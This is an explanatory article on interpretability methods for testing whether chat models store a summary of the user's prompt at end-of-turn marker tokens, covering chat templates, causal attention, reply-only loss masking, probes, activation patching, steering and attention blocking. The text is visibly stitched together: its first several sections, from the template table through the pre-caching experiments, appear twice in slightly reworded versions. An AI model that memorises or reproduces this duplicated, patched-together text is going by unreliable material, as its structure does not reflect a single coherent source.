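# Do chat models store a summary of the prompt in end-of-turn tokens, and how can this be tested?

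## The conversation format and how information moves between tokens

A chat model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and reply to users in a fixed conversation format. It starts as a base model, which learns only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if completing a quiz, while a chat model answers that it is Paris. The main point of Hugging Face's developer guide, *Chat templates*, is that all such models, chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens.

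The model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, including marker tokens that show who is speaking and where each message ends. One of these, the end-of-turn token, closes the user's message and has no content of its own. The question is whether the model still gathers information about the whole message at that token and uses it when writing the reply.

### One question in three formats

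A chat template is code that turns a list of messages into a single flat sequence. Template tokens are the tokens it adds around the messages, including role names and line breaks, and content tokens are the user's own words. The table shows one short exchange in three formats, with each column read from top to bottom. The Gemma column follows Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, and the Llama 3 column follows Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The last column shows ChatML, which began at OpenAI, and follows Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*.

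| Part of the sequence | Gemma, up to Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role header of the user's message | turn-opening marker, "user", line break | header-opening marker, "user", header-closing marker, blank line | turn-opening marker, "user", line break |
| Content tokens | What is France's capital? | What is France's capital? | What is France's capital? |
| End-of-turn token | end_of_turn | eot_id | im_end |
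| Separator | line break | none | line break |
| Role header of the reply | turn-opening marker, "model" | header-opening marker, "assistant", header-closing marker | turn-opening marker, "assistant" |
| Last prompt token | line break | blank line | line break |
| Reply | Paris, then end_of_turn | Paris, then eot_id | Paris, then im_end |

In all three, the last prompt token comes four places after the end-of-turn token, provided the tokenizer treats the role name and each run of line breaks as one token. Small formatting choices change which token is last. Google's guide defines the prompt's ending as the reply header plus a line break, but its sample prompt stops at the word "model". Qwen3, which uses a version of ChatML, adds an empty pair of thinking markers after the header when the user turns off its reasoning mode. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a paper on text embeddings, uses the line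 break after those markers as its final position. So two experiments on "the last token of the prompt" may be about different tokens, neither of which is necessarily the end-of-turn token.

The formats are conventions that developers set during fine-tuning. Llama 3's base models have no prompt format, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers; Zephyr ends each message with a general end-of-sequence token. Google replaced its turn markers in Gemma 4, according to its *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, so only Gemma 3 and earlier models use end_of_turn.

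As the last row of the table shows, the chat model also produces the end-of-turn token to finish a reply. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation mainly describes this use, in which the token signals to the surrounding software that generation is over. In a longer conversation, the same token appears after both the user's messages and the model's. Unless noted otherwise, "the end-of-turn token" here means the one that closes the user's latest message.

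Most descriptions treat these markers as punctuation. Google says they indicate roles and separate turns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that header tokens give the source and destination of a message and that termination tokens indicate when human and AI should alternate. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, makes the strongest claim, that chat markers are "structural delimiters" which developers do not train to carry semantic meaning. That is a fair account of what the designers intended, but experiments are needed to find out what a trained model computes at those positions.

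The claim that template tokens are important to a model's chat ability is weaker than the claim that they store a summary of the prompt, though the two are easy to confuse. Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, hypothesized that these tokens are critical to chat ability. When they adapted chat models to new languages, they copied the tokens' input and output weights back from the original model. Those weights are the same for every prompt, so they can help signal that a reply is due but cannot hold a summary of a particular message. Any such summary would have to be in the vectors that the model computes afresh for each prompt.

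### What a token can read

All the models in the table are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network processes the result at each position separately. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) describe these steps in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* as a read operation followed by a compute operation. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to the vector that came in, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

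Attention works through three vectors that the model derives from each position's activation: a query, a key and a value. The query at position *i* expresses what that position is looking for, and the key at position *j* expresses what is on offer there. Their match sets how much of *j*'s value flows to *i*:

$$
o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad
a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}
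$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are queries, keys and values, *d* is the dimension of each key, and *o* is the attention output at position *i*. The weights *a* are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel with different weights.

The limit *j ≤ i* makes the attention causal, meaning that a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Roitman writes the same rule as a mask that adds minus infinity to the score of every future token, which makes that token's weight zero. In the example question, the activation at "France's" cannot depend on "capital", because that word comes later.

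The question mark at the end can already attend to the entire question, but nothing at that position shows whether the message is over or another sentence will follow. The end-of-turn token is the first marker that can attend to the whole message, and the first position of any kind at which the message is known to be complete.

When the reply begins, the keys and values of all earlier positions are still available, normally because the software stores them to avoid processing the prompt again for each new word. A reply token can therefore get information from "France's" either by attending to it directly or by attending to a later position, such as the end-of-turn token, that has already taken in some of that information. Both routes are also available at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first word of the reply. Attention blocking, which cuts chosen links between positions,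 is used to tell these routes apart.

Information takes more layers to reach later tokens through the end-of-turn token than directly from the prompt. Attention in a given layer uses keys and values computed from the activations entering that layer. So if the end-of-turn token picks up the topic of a question in layer 10, later tokens can read it there only from layer 11 onwards. If a summary forms near the final layer, later tokens have few layers left in which to use it. No later token reads the end-of-turn token's activation after the final layer, which is used only to predict the next token.

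### What training on replies does at the markers

In pretraining, every token of the text is a target and the model incurs a loss for predicting it badly. Fine-tuning for chat usually narrows this to the replies. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, gives the loss as

$$
L=-\sum_j m_j\,\log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j})
$$

where *m* is 1 if the token *t* belongs to the desired reply and 0 if it belongs to the input. Lambert describes this masking of the prompt as the usual practice for instruction tuning and for other post-training methods as well.

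The output at each position is a prediction of the next token. At Gemma's end_of_turn, the next token is a line break that belongs to the prompt, so the formula leaves that prediction out of the loss. The same is true at the line break after it and at the turn-opening marker. At the last prompt token, however, the next token is the first word of the reply, so the prediction counts in full. Information about the prompt at that position may simply be what the model uses to predict that word.

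Fine-tuning can still shape what happens at the end-of-turn token, by a longer path. Wu and colleagues split the training gradient according to where the model does a computation and where the loss arises:

$$
\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j
$$

The model uses the same weights θ at every position, but suppose each position *i* had its own copy, θ*ᵢ*, and let *j* be the position of a prediction. The gradient terms with *j = i* adjust what the model computes at a position to improve the prediction made there. The "off-diagonal" terms, with *j > i*, adjust it to improve later predictions. If the loss covers replies only, the *j = i* term is zero for the end-of-turn token, and only the off-diagonal terms remain. Fine-tuning therefore trains the model to store information at this position only because later tokens use it, either directly or through another marker.

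Dropping the mask would change little. Once the user's message has ended, the template dictates the next token, and a model that has learnt the template predicts it with almost no loss to learn from. For the same reason, Roitman's advice to mask the loss on structural tokens does not bear on storage. Masking stops the model from learning to predict the markers, but the loss on later tokens that attend to the markers can still train the model to store information there.

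Fine-tuning only on replies doesn't score the model's predictions at either the end-of-turn markers or the prompt's content tokens. It changes what the model computes at both only through the later tokens that attend to them. This training therefore allows the model to store information at the markers, but doesn't favour storing it there over elsewhere in the prompt.

### Why a summary might form there, and why it might not

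The main reason to expect a summary in the end-of-turn token is that the model has spare capacity there. At an ordinary word, the model has to use the activation to work out what comes next, which leaves less room for information that might be useful later. At the end-of-turn token, it doesn't have to work out what comes next, but the position still passes through every layer and can read the complete message. The token also appears in every conversation, in the same place relative to the reply. If many reply tokens need the same fact about the prompt, such as its language or whether to refuse it, working that out once seems to take less computation than working it out again at every word.

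Wu and colleagues tested whether transformers prepare information in this way at all. In what they call "pre-caching", a model computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help later ones. In the alternative, "breadcrumbs", the computations that help the current prediction also happen to help later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot adjust what the model computes at earlier positions. A myopic model can still learn to use information from earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute anything there for the sake of later predictions.

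In an artificial task built to reward preparation, each position received a random number, and the right answer was usually that number. Occasionally it was a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers, which a small two-layer model could compute well only if each earlier position had already computed the sine of its own number. Ordinary models learnt to compute these sines in advance even when the sum was the answer only one time in a hundred, so about nine in ten sines were never needed. Their normalised loss in that setting was 0.096. The myopic models' loss was 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

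Natural text gave a much weaker effect. The team trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version with no access to earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare information for later positions. The gap grew in larger models, up to the biggest Pythia model they tried, which had 2.8 billion parameters. None of these were chat models, and every position in ordinary text has its own next word to predict, which the end-of-turn token lacks. I expect the GPT-2 figure to understate the effect that could occur at an end-of-turn token, but these experiments don't show how large that effect would be.

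## The conversation format and how information moves between tokens

A chat model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions and reply to users in a fixed conversation format. It starts as a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in ordinary text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) illustrates the difference with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model may continue by asking for the capitals of Germany and Italy, while a chat model answers that it is Paris. The main point of Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* is that both kinds of model continue a sequence of tokens.

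A chat model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, including marker tokens that show who is speaking and where each message ends. The end-of-turn token closes the user's message and has no content of its own. The model might still gather information about the whole message at that token and use it to write the reply. Whether it does is a question for interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside such models.

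### One question in three formats

A chat template is code that turns a list of messages into the flat sequence. Template tokens are the tokens it inserts around the messages, including role names and line breaks, and content tokens are the user's own words. The table shows one short exchange in three formats, each read from top to bottom. The Gemma column follows Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, and the Llama 3 column follows Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The last column shows ChatML, which began at OpenAI, and follows Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*.

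| Part of the sequence | Gemma, up to Gemma 3 | Llama 3 | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role header of the user's message | turn-opening marker, "user", line break | header-opening marker, "user", header-closing marker, blank line | turn-opening marker, "user", line break |
| Content tokens | What is France's capital? | What is France's capital? | What is France's capital? |
| End-of-turn token | end_of_turn | eot_id | im_end |
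| Separator | line break | none | line break |
| Role header of the reply | turn-opening marker, "model" | header-opening marker, "assistant", header-closing marker | turn-opening marker, "assistant" |
| Last prompt token | line break | blank line | line break |
| Reply | Paris, then end_of_turn | Paris, then eot_id | Paris, then im_end |

In all three, the last prompt token comes four places after the end-of-turn token, provided the tokenizer treats the role name and each run of line breaks as one token. Small formatting choices change this position. Google's guide defines the prompt's ending as the reply header plus a line break, but its sample prompt stops at the word "model". Qwen3, which uses a version of ChatML, adds an empty pair of thinking markers after the header when the user turns off its reasoning mode. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a paper on text embeddings, uses the line break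 after those markers as its final position. So two experiments on "the last token of the prompt" may involve different tokens, and neither is necessarily the end-of-turn token.

The formats are conventions that developers set during fine-tuning. Llama 3's base models have no prompt format, according to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were fine-tuned from the same base model but use different markers. Google replaced its turn markers in Gemma 4, according to its *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, so end_of_turn is the marker for Gemma 3 and earlier versions.

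The end-of-turn token has a second use, shown in the last row of the table, where the chat model produces it to finish a reply. Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation mainly describes this use, in which the token signals to the surrounding software that generation is over. In a longer conversation, the same token appears after both the user's messages and the model's. The relevant token for a summary of the prompt is the one that closes the user's latest message.

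Most descriptions treat all these markers as punctuation. Google says they indicate roles and delineate turns. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that header tokens give the source and destination of a message and that termination tokens indicate when human and AI should alternate. Roitman (2026) makes the strongest claim in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, calling chat markers "structural delimiters" that developers do not train to carry semantic meaning. These are fair accounts of what the designers wanted, but what a trained model computes at those positions is an empirical question.

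Template tokens, including end-of-turn markers, can be important to a chat model without storing a summary of the prompt. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) hypothesized that these tokens are critical to a model's chat ability. When they adapted chat models to new languages, they copied the tokens' input and output weights back from the original model. Those weights are the same for every prompt, so they can help signal that a reply is due but cannot hold a summary of a particular message. Testing for a summary requires examining the vectors that the model computes afresh for each prompt.

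### What a token can read

All the models in the table are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is called an activation. Within a layer, attention first brings in information from other positions, and then a feed-forward network processes the result at each position separately. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes these steps as a read operation followed by a compute operation. Each step adds its output to the vector it received, and researchers call the running total the residual stream.

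Attention works through three vectors that the model derives from each position's activation: a query, a key and a value. The query at position *i* expresses what that position is looking for, and the key at position *j* expresses what is on offer there. Their match sets how much of *j*'s value flows to *i*:

$$
o_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad
a_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)}
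$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are queries, keys and values, *d* is the length of a key, and *o* is the attention output at position *i*. The weights *a* are positive and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of values. Each layer computes several of these averages in parallel, in separate "heads" with different weights.

The limit *j ≤ i* makes the attention causal, meaning that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Roitman writes the same rule as a mask that adds minus infinity to the score of every future token, which makes that token's weight zero. In the example question, the activation at "France's" cannot depend on "capital", because that word comes later.

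The end-of-turn token is the first token that can attend to the whole message and also marks it as complete. A question mark at the end of the message can already attend to the entire question, but another sentence might follow it.

When the reply begins, the keys and values of all earlier positions are still available. Software normally stores them so that the model need not process the prompt again for each new token. A reply token can therefore get information from "France's" either directly, by reading the key and value at that position, or indirectly, by reading a later position, such as the end-of-turn token, that has already taken in something from "France's". Both routes are also open to the last prompt token, from which the model predicts the first token of the reply. Researchers use attention blocking, which cuts chosen links between positions, to tell these routes apart.

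Information takes more layers to reach later tokens through the end-of-turn token than directly from the prompt. Attention in a given layer uses keys and values computed from the activations entering that layer. So if the end-of-turn token picks up the topic of a question in layer 10, later tokens can read it there only from layer 11 onwards. A summary that forms near the last layer leaves few layers in which later tokens could use it. No later token reads the end-of-turn token's activation after the final layer, which the model uses only to predict the next token.

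### What training on replies does at the markers

In pretraining, every token of the text is a target and the model incurs a loss for predicting it badly. Fine-tuning for chat usually narrows this to the replies. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, gives the loss in a form equivalent to

$$
L=-\sum_j m_j\,\log p_\theta(t_j\mid t_{<j})
$$

where *m* is 1 if the token *t* belongs to the desired reply and 0 if it belongs to the input. Lambert describes this masking of the prompt as the practice in instruction tuning and in other post-training methods as well.

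The output at each position is a prediction of the next token. At Gemma's end_of_turn, the next token is a line break that belongs to the prompt, so the loss formula ignores the prediction. The same is true at each later marker in the table, through the word "model". The last prompt token is followed by the first word of the reply, so the loss counts that prediction in full. Information about the prompt at that position may simply be part of predicting that word.

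Fine-tuning can still shape what happens at the end-of-turn token, by a longer path. Wu and colleagues split the training gradient according to where the model does a computation and where the loss arises:

$$
\nabla_\theta \ell=\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j
$$

The model uses the same weights θ at every position, but we can imagine a separate copy θ*ᵢ* for each position *i*. The gradient terms with *j = i*, where *j* is the position of the prediction, adjust the computation at a position to improve its own prediction. The "off-diagonal" terms, with *j > i*, adjust it to improve later predictions. If the loss covers only replies, the *j = i* term is zero for the end-of-turn token, so only the off-diagonal terms remain. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model to store information at this position only if later positions use it, directly or through another marker.

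Removing the loss mask would change little. Once the user's message has ended, the template dictates the next token, so a model that has learnt the template predicts it almost perfectly and has almost no loss to learn from. Roitman's advice to mask the loss on structural tokens doesn't rule out storage either. Masking stops the model from learning to predict the markers, but the loss on later tokens that attend to the markers can still train the model to store information there.

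Fine-tuning also leaves the predictions at content tokens mostly unscored, and the training signal likewise reaches those tokens through the later tokens that attend to them. Reply-only training therefore lets the model store information at the markers, but doesn't favour them over other positions in the prompt.

### Why a summary might form there, and why it might not

The main reason to expect a summary in end-of-turn tokens is that they have spare capacity. At an ordinary word, the model has to use the activation to predict what comes next, which leaves less room for information it might need later. What follows an end-of-turn token is almost entirely predictable, but the model still applies every layer there and can attend to the complete message. The token also appears in the same place relative to the reply in every conversation. If many reply tokens need the same fact about the prompt,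 such as its language or whether to refuse it, computing that fact once seems more efficient than recomputing it at every word.

Wu and colleagues tested whether transformers prepare information in this way. In what they call "pre-caching", a model computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help with later ones. Under the alternative, "breadcrumbs", the computations that help with the current prediction also happen to help with later ones. To distinguish these, they trained "myopic" models, in which the loss at one position cannot adjust what the model computes at earlier positions. A myopic model can still learn to use information from earlier positions, but it isn't trained to compute that information for later use.

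In an artificial task that rewards preparation, each position received a random number. The right answer was usually that number, but occasionally it was a sum of sines of the ten numbers before it. A small two-layer model can compute this sum far more easily if each earlier position has already computed its own sine. Ordinary models learnt to do this even when the sum came up only one time in a hundred, so that about nine in ten of the sines were never used. Their normalised loss in that setting was 0.096. The myopic models had a loss of 1.10, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero.

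Natural text gave a much weaker effect. Among GPT-2 models of 124 million parameters trained from scratch, the ordinary one reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a version with no access to earlier positions reached only 5.33. So the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare information for later positions. The gap grew with model size, up to the 2.8 billion parameters of the largest Pythia model tested. None of these were chat models, and in ordinary text every position has a next word of its own to predict, which the end-of-turn token in effect lacks. The GPT-2 result may therefore understate the effect at an end-of-turn token, but these experiments don't show by how much.

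Work on filler tokens is more relevant. These are meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, that give a model extra positions to compute in before it answers. On a multiplication task, Wu and colleagues found evidence that pre-caching accounts for the computation at these tokens. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes a method that extracts lists of words from a model's internal state and gives them to a second model, which has to identify the number, city or chemical element they represent. A hint about the type of answer made the method more accurate, but it could recover simple intermediate results without one. Meaningless tokens can evidently hold results specific to a prompt, at least in tasks where extra positions are useful.

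Reward models also show that a transformer can learn to store an assessment of a whole text at its last position. Developers train these models to score replies, and Lambert notes that they often compute the score from the activation at the end-of-sequence token. However, the training loss for a reward model applies directly to that position, while no such loss applies to the marker after a user's message.

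However, later tokens can read the original prompt directly, so a summary is useful only if it saves the model some work, and for much of what a reply needs it would save little. A summary would also lose information, because the activation at one position has a fixed width, while a thousand-token prompt produces a thousand activations in every layer. If the reply has to repeat a telephone number, for example, the original digits are a better source than a summary of them. An end-of-turn token is therefore more likely to store coarse properties of the prompt, such as topic or tone, than details.

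A marker's activations can also contain information that the model doesn't use there. Attention heads that learnt in pretraining to carry context forward operate at every position, including markers. A probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, might therefore recover the question's topic from the end-of-turn token even if no later token retrieves it from there.

Spare capacity also doesn't distinguish the end-of-turn token from its neighbours. In Gemma's format, the line break, the turn-opening marker and the word "model" are also followed by fixed tokens, and they can attend to the same message as well as to the end-of-turn token. A summary could form at any token in this group or be spread across several, and an experiment that treats the group as one unit cannot show which.

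## Turning the question into testable claims

The statement "The summary is stored in the end-of-turn token" combines four claims, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

| Claim | Meaning | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The activation at the end-of-turn token holds information about the prompt. | The activation doesn't vary with the property in question, so no method can recover the property from it at any layer. |
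| Use | Later tokens read that information from the end-of-turn token, and it affects the reply. | Swapping in the activation from a prompt with a different property never changes the reply, even when researchers swap the neighbouring markers as well. |
| Dependence | The reply needs the information at the end-of-turn token because other routes don't suffice. | The reply keeps the property when no later token can read the end-of-turn token. |
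| Origin | Fine-tuning created or strengthened this storage. | The base model shows the same effects, equally strongly, on the same conversations. |

Each claim concerns a particular property of the prompt, such as its topic or the language it asks for, because a model may store one property at the marker and not another. Dependence implies use, and use implies presence, so if swapping the activation changes the reply, the information is there, even if a probe missed it. None of these establishes origin, since a base model might already store information this way.

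The easiest claim to support is presence, meaning that end-of-turn tokens contain some information about the prompt. These tokens can attend to the whole message, so it would be surprising if they didn't encode something as coarse as the requested language.

### An invented pair of prompts

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chat model stores the requested language at the end-of-turn token. The prompts and all the numbers here are invented. One prompt is "Reply in French. Begin with 'Apollo 11:' and describe the mission." The other is identical except that it asks for German. If "French" and "German" are one token each, every marker has the same position in both prompts, and the researchers can swap activations position by position. Prompts of unequal length need more care. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, copies activations only along the length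 that two texts share, which could put an end-of-turn activation in the wrong place or leave it out.

The researchers write "Apollo 11:" into the reply themselves and score the next word by subtracting the logit of "Diese" from the logit of "Cette", the German and French words for "this". A logit is the raw value the model gives a candidate token before converting it to a probability. The French prompt scores 4, so "Cette" is about 55 times as likely as "Diese". The German prompt scores −2, so "Diese" is about seven times as likely as "Cette".

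The fixed opening avoids a problem at the last prompt token, where the activation must encode the prediction of the reply's first word. Replacing that activation after the final layer replaces the prediction itself, so the first word changes whether or not the model stored a summary. The same problem affects any experiment that replaces all the markers as a group, because the group includes the last prompt token. Only changes in later reply words can be evidence that the model stored something for later use.

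Letting the model write a whole reply doesn't solve this. If a swapped activation changes only the first word, from "Diese" to "Cette", the rest of the reply will probably be in French because the model continues the text it has begun. After "Apollo 11:", which is the same in both languages, the model has to get the language of the next word from the prompt or its markers.

### Probes for presence

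A linear probe takes the activation *h* at the end-of-turn token after one layer and computes

$$
p(\text{French}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}
$$

Researchers fit the weights *w* and *b* on labelled prompts, then measure the probe's accuracy on new ones.

High accuracy can come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noted that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task if the representation has lost nothing of the input. They proposed training a second probe on a control task with random labels and subtracting its accuracy:

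$$
\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{real labels}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{control labels}}
$$

Their main test was part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model. In the control task, each word received a random tag and kept it wherever it appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was almost exactly as accurate as the linear probe on the real tags, but it would have been a much worse guide to what ELMo represents.

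This control doesn't work at an end-of-turn token. The word is always the same, so every example would get the same random label, and a probe could score 100 per cent by always giving that answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a more suitable control. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when patched into another run. Early positions succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat it by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

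For the language example, researchers can shuffle the "French" and "German" labels among the prompts and retrain the probe on end-of-turn activations. The retrained probe should score close to chance on properly separate test prompts, so this control mostly catches leaks, such as near-duplicate prompts in the training and test sets. A stricter control gives each topic a random label, which stays the same in both sets. A probe that learns these labels can recognise topics, so it could appear to detect French if, say, most of the French requests were about cooking. Balancing topics across languages removes that shortcut.

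Control scores need careful interpretation. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, which made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that the representation contributes nothing to success on random labels. When selectivity is low, researchers also cannot tell whether the probe used relevant structure or spurious features, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

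Even a selective probe shows little about the end-of-turn token in particular unless researchers compare that token with other positions. The obvious comparison is the last content token, the final token of the user's message, which comes immediately before the end-of-turn token and can attend to almost the same text. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) defines both positions for the chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. If a probe finds the requested language equally well at both, the model may simply be carrying that information forward at every position.

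A higher score at the end-of-turn token isn't conclusive either. That token is always the same, while the last content token may be a question mark in one prompt and a noun in another, which adds variation the probe has to ignore. A probe might therefore detect the language more easily at the end-of-turn token even if the activation there holds no more information about it. Ending every prompt with the same sentence makes the comparison fairer. Hewitt and Liang met a similar problem when comparing layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

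A linear probe can fail even when the property is present, since the model might encode it in a form the probe can't read. A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. For example, work on rhyming verse has found that some models hold information about the rhyme at line breaks but don't use it from that position. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to intervene in the model.

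### Patching for use

Activation patching takes three runs. In the example, the researchers first run the French prompt, called the clean prompt, and save the activations at its end-of-turn token. They then run the German prompt, called the corrupted prompt, to get a baseline. Finally, they run the German prompt again but overwrite its end-of-turn activations with the saved French ones. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, put the result on a common scale:

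$$
\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}
$$

Zero means that the patch did nothing, and one means that it fully restored the clean score. If the patched German prompt scores 2.5, recovery is

$$
\frac{2.5-(-2)}{4-(-2)}=\frac{4.5}{6}=0.75
$$

The content tokens still contain the request for German, but "Cette" is now about 12 times as likely as "Diese". Later tokens must get the language from the end-of-turn token, either directly or through the markers after it.

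The choice of layers to patch determines how much of the end-of-turn marker's influence this captures. If researchers patch only one layer, later tokens can still read German from the marker's earlier layers. The marker also continues to attend to the German message in the remaining layers, which may partly overwrite the patch. To replace everything that later tokens can read at that position, researchers have to patch it at every layer, as in this example. Patching one layer at a time can then show where the information enters and where later tokens retrieve it.

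A patch can reveal only the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian version finds the parts of the model that respond to the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" finds those that respond to the landmark. Neither finds parts that respond the same way to both prompts. The Apollo example can therefore reveal stored information about the requested language but not about the topic, which is the same in both prompts.

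The direction of patching also matters. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, patching clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the originals were necessary. Suppose the second prompt requested no language, and the model replied in French if either the content tokens or the end-of-turn token indicated French. Patching the end-of-turn activations from the French prompt into the neutral one would produce French. The opposite patch would change nothing, because the content tokens would still indicate French. If the model needed both sources, the first patch would change nothing and the second would stop the model replying in French.

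Comparing a French prompt with a German one is a different kind of test, because the two prompts contradict each other. If putting the German marker into the French prompt made the model reply in German, that would show that the marker overrides the rest of the prompt when they conflict, but not that the model depends on it. Testing whether the model needs the marker requires removing the marker's information without adding a contradiction.

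#### When a patch damages the model

Some recovery can come from damage alone. Before patching, the model strongly favours "Diese" on the German prompt. If a patch disrupted the model so badly that it favoured neither word, the score would rise from −2 to 0, giving a recovery of 0.33 without any French information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this weakness of logit differences and recommend checking the two answers separately. A score of 2.5 is harder to explain this way, since damage alone shouldn't make the model favour French. The researchers can also patch in the end-of-turn activation from another German prompt on a different topic, which should leave the score close to −2.

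Some ways of corrupting a prompt disrupt the model's normal operation more than others. Zhang and Nanda compared replacing words with similar ones against adding random noise to the words' vectors. In a factual recall task with GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. In a smaller GPT-2, they studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end with "Mary". Replacing names kept the relevant attention pattern intact, with the roles of the names exchanged. With noise, an early attention head that normally detects the repeated name largely stopped doing so. They recommend word replacement for this reason.

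Setting an activation to zero carries a similar risk, and *reward-lens* describes that option as outside the model's normal range by construction. Deleting the end-of-turn token from the text leaves the user's message unfinished, so the model may continue it instead of replying. In either case, a bad reply could mean that the model has lost the summary, or only that it no longer processes the input as a normal conversation. It is safer to replace the activations with ones from the same token in other prompts.

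#### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation instead of replacing the whole vector:

$$
h' = h+\alpha u
$$

Here *u* could be the average end-of-turn activation for French requests minus the average for German ones, and α sets the strength. If adding *u* only at the end-of-turn token makes later words French, then that direction at that position can affect the output language. Adding *u* at every token, as researchers often do to control a model's behaviour, doesn't show where the model normally keeps the information. Two useful controls are adding a random direction of the same length at the end-of-turn token and adding *u* at the last content token. Steering with a large enough α can also produce effects that never occur in ordinary use, so results at modest values of α are more convincing.

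### Blocking for dependence

Attention blocking leaves the activations alone and cuts the links by which later tokens read them. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, do this by extending the causal mask. They add a term *M* to each attention score, set to minus infinity for the links they want to cut and to zero for the other earlier positions:

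$$
\text{score}_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}+M_{ij}
$$

Position *i* then receives nothing from a blocked position *j* in that layer. The remaining attention weights increase so that they still sum to one, which gives more influence to the positions that *i* can still attend to.

Geva and colleagues studied how GPT-2 and GPT-J, both base models, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with a fact. They blocked the last token's access to selected earlier words, across nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking access to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking access to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues stress that blocking shows where information travels, whereas patching shows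 where it is located.

Blocking access to a position in only one layer is rarely enough, because a token can read the same information in the next layer. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024), a study of a small model trained on symbolic reasoning, blocks the final token's access to what it calls register tokens in both of the last two layers to prevent this. To claim that a reply got nothing from a position, researchers have to block access to it in all layers.

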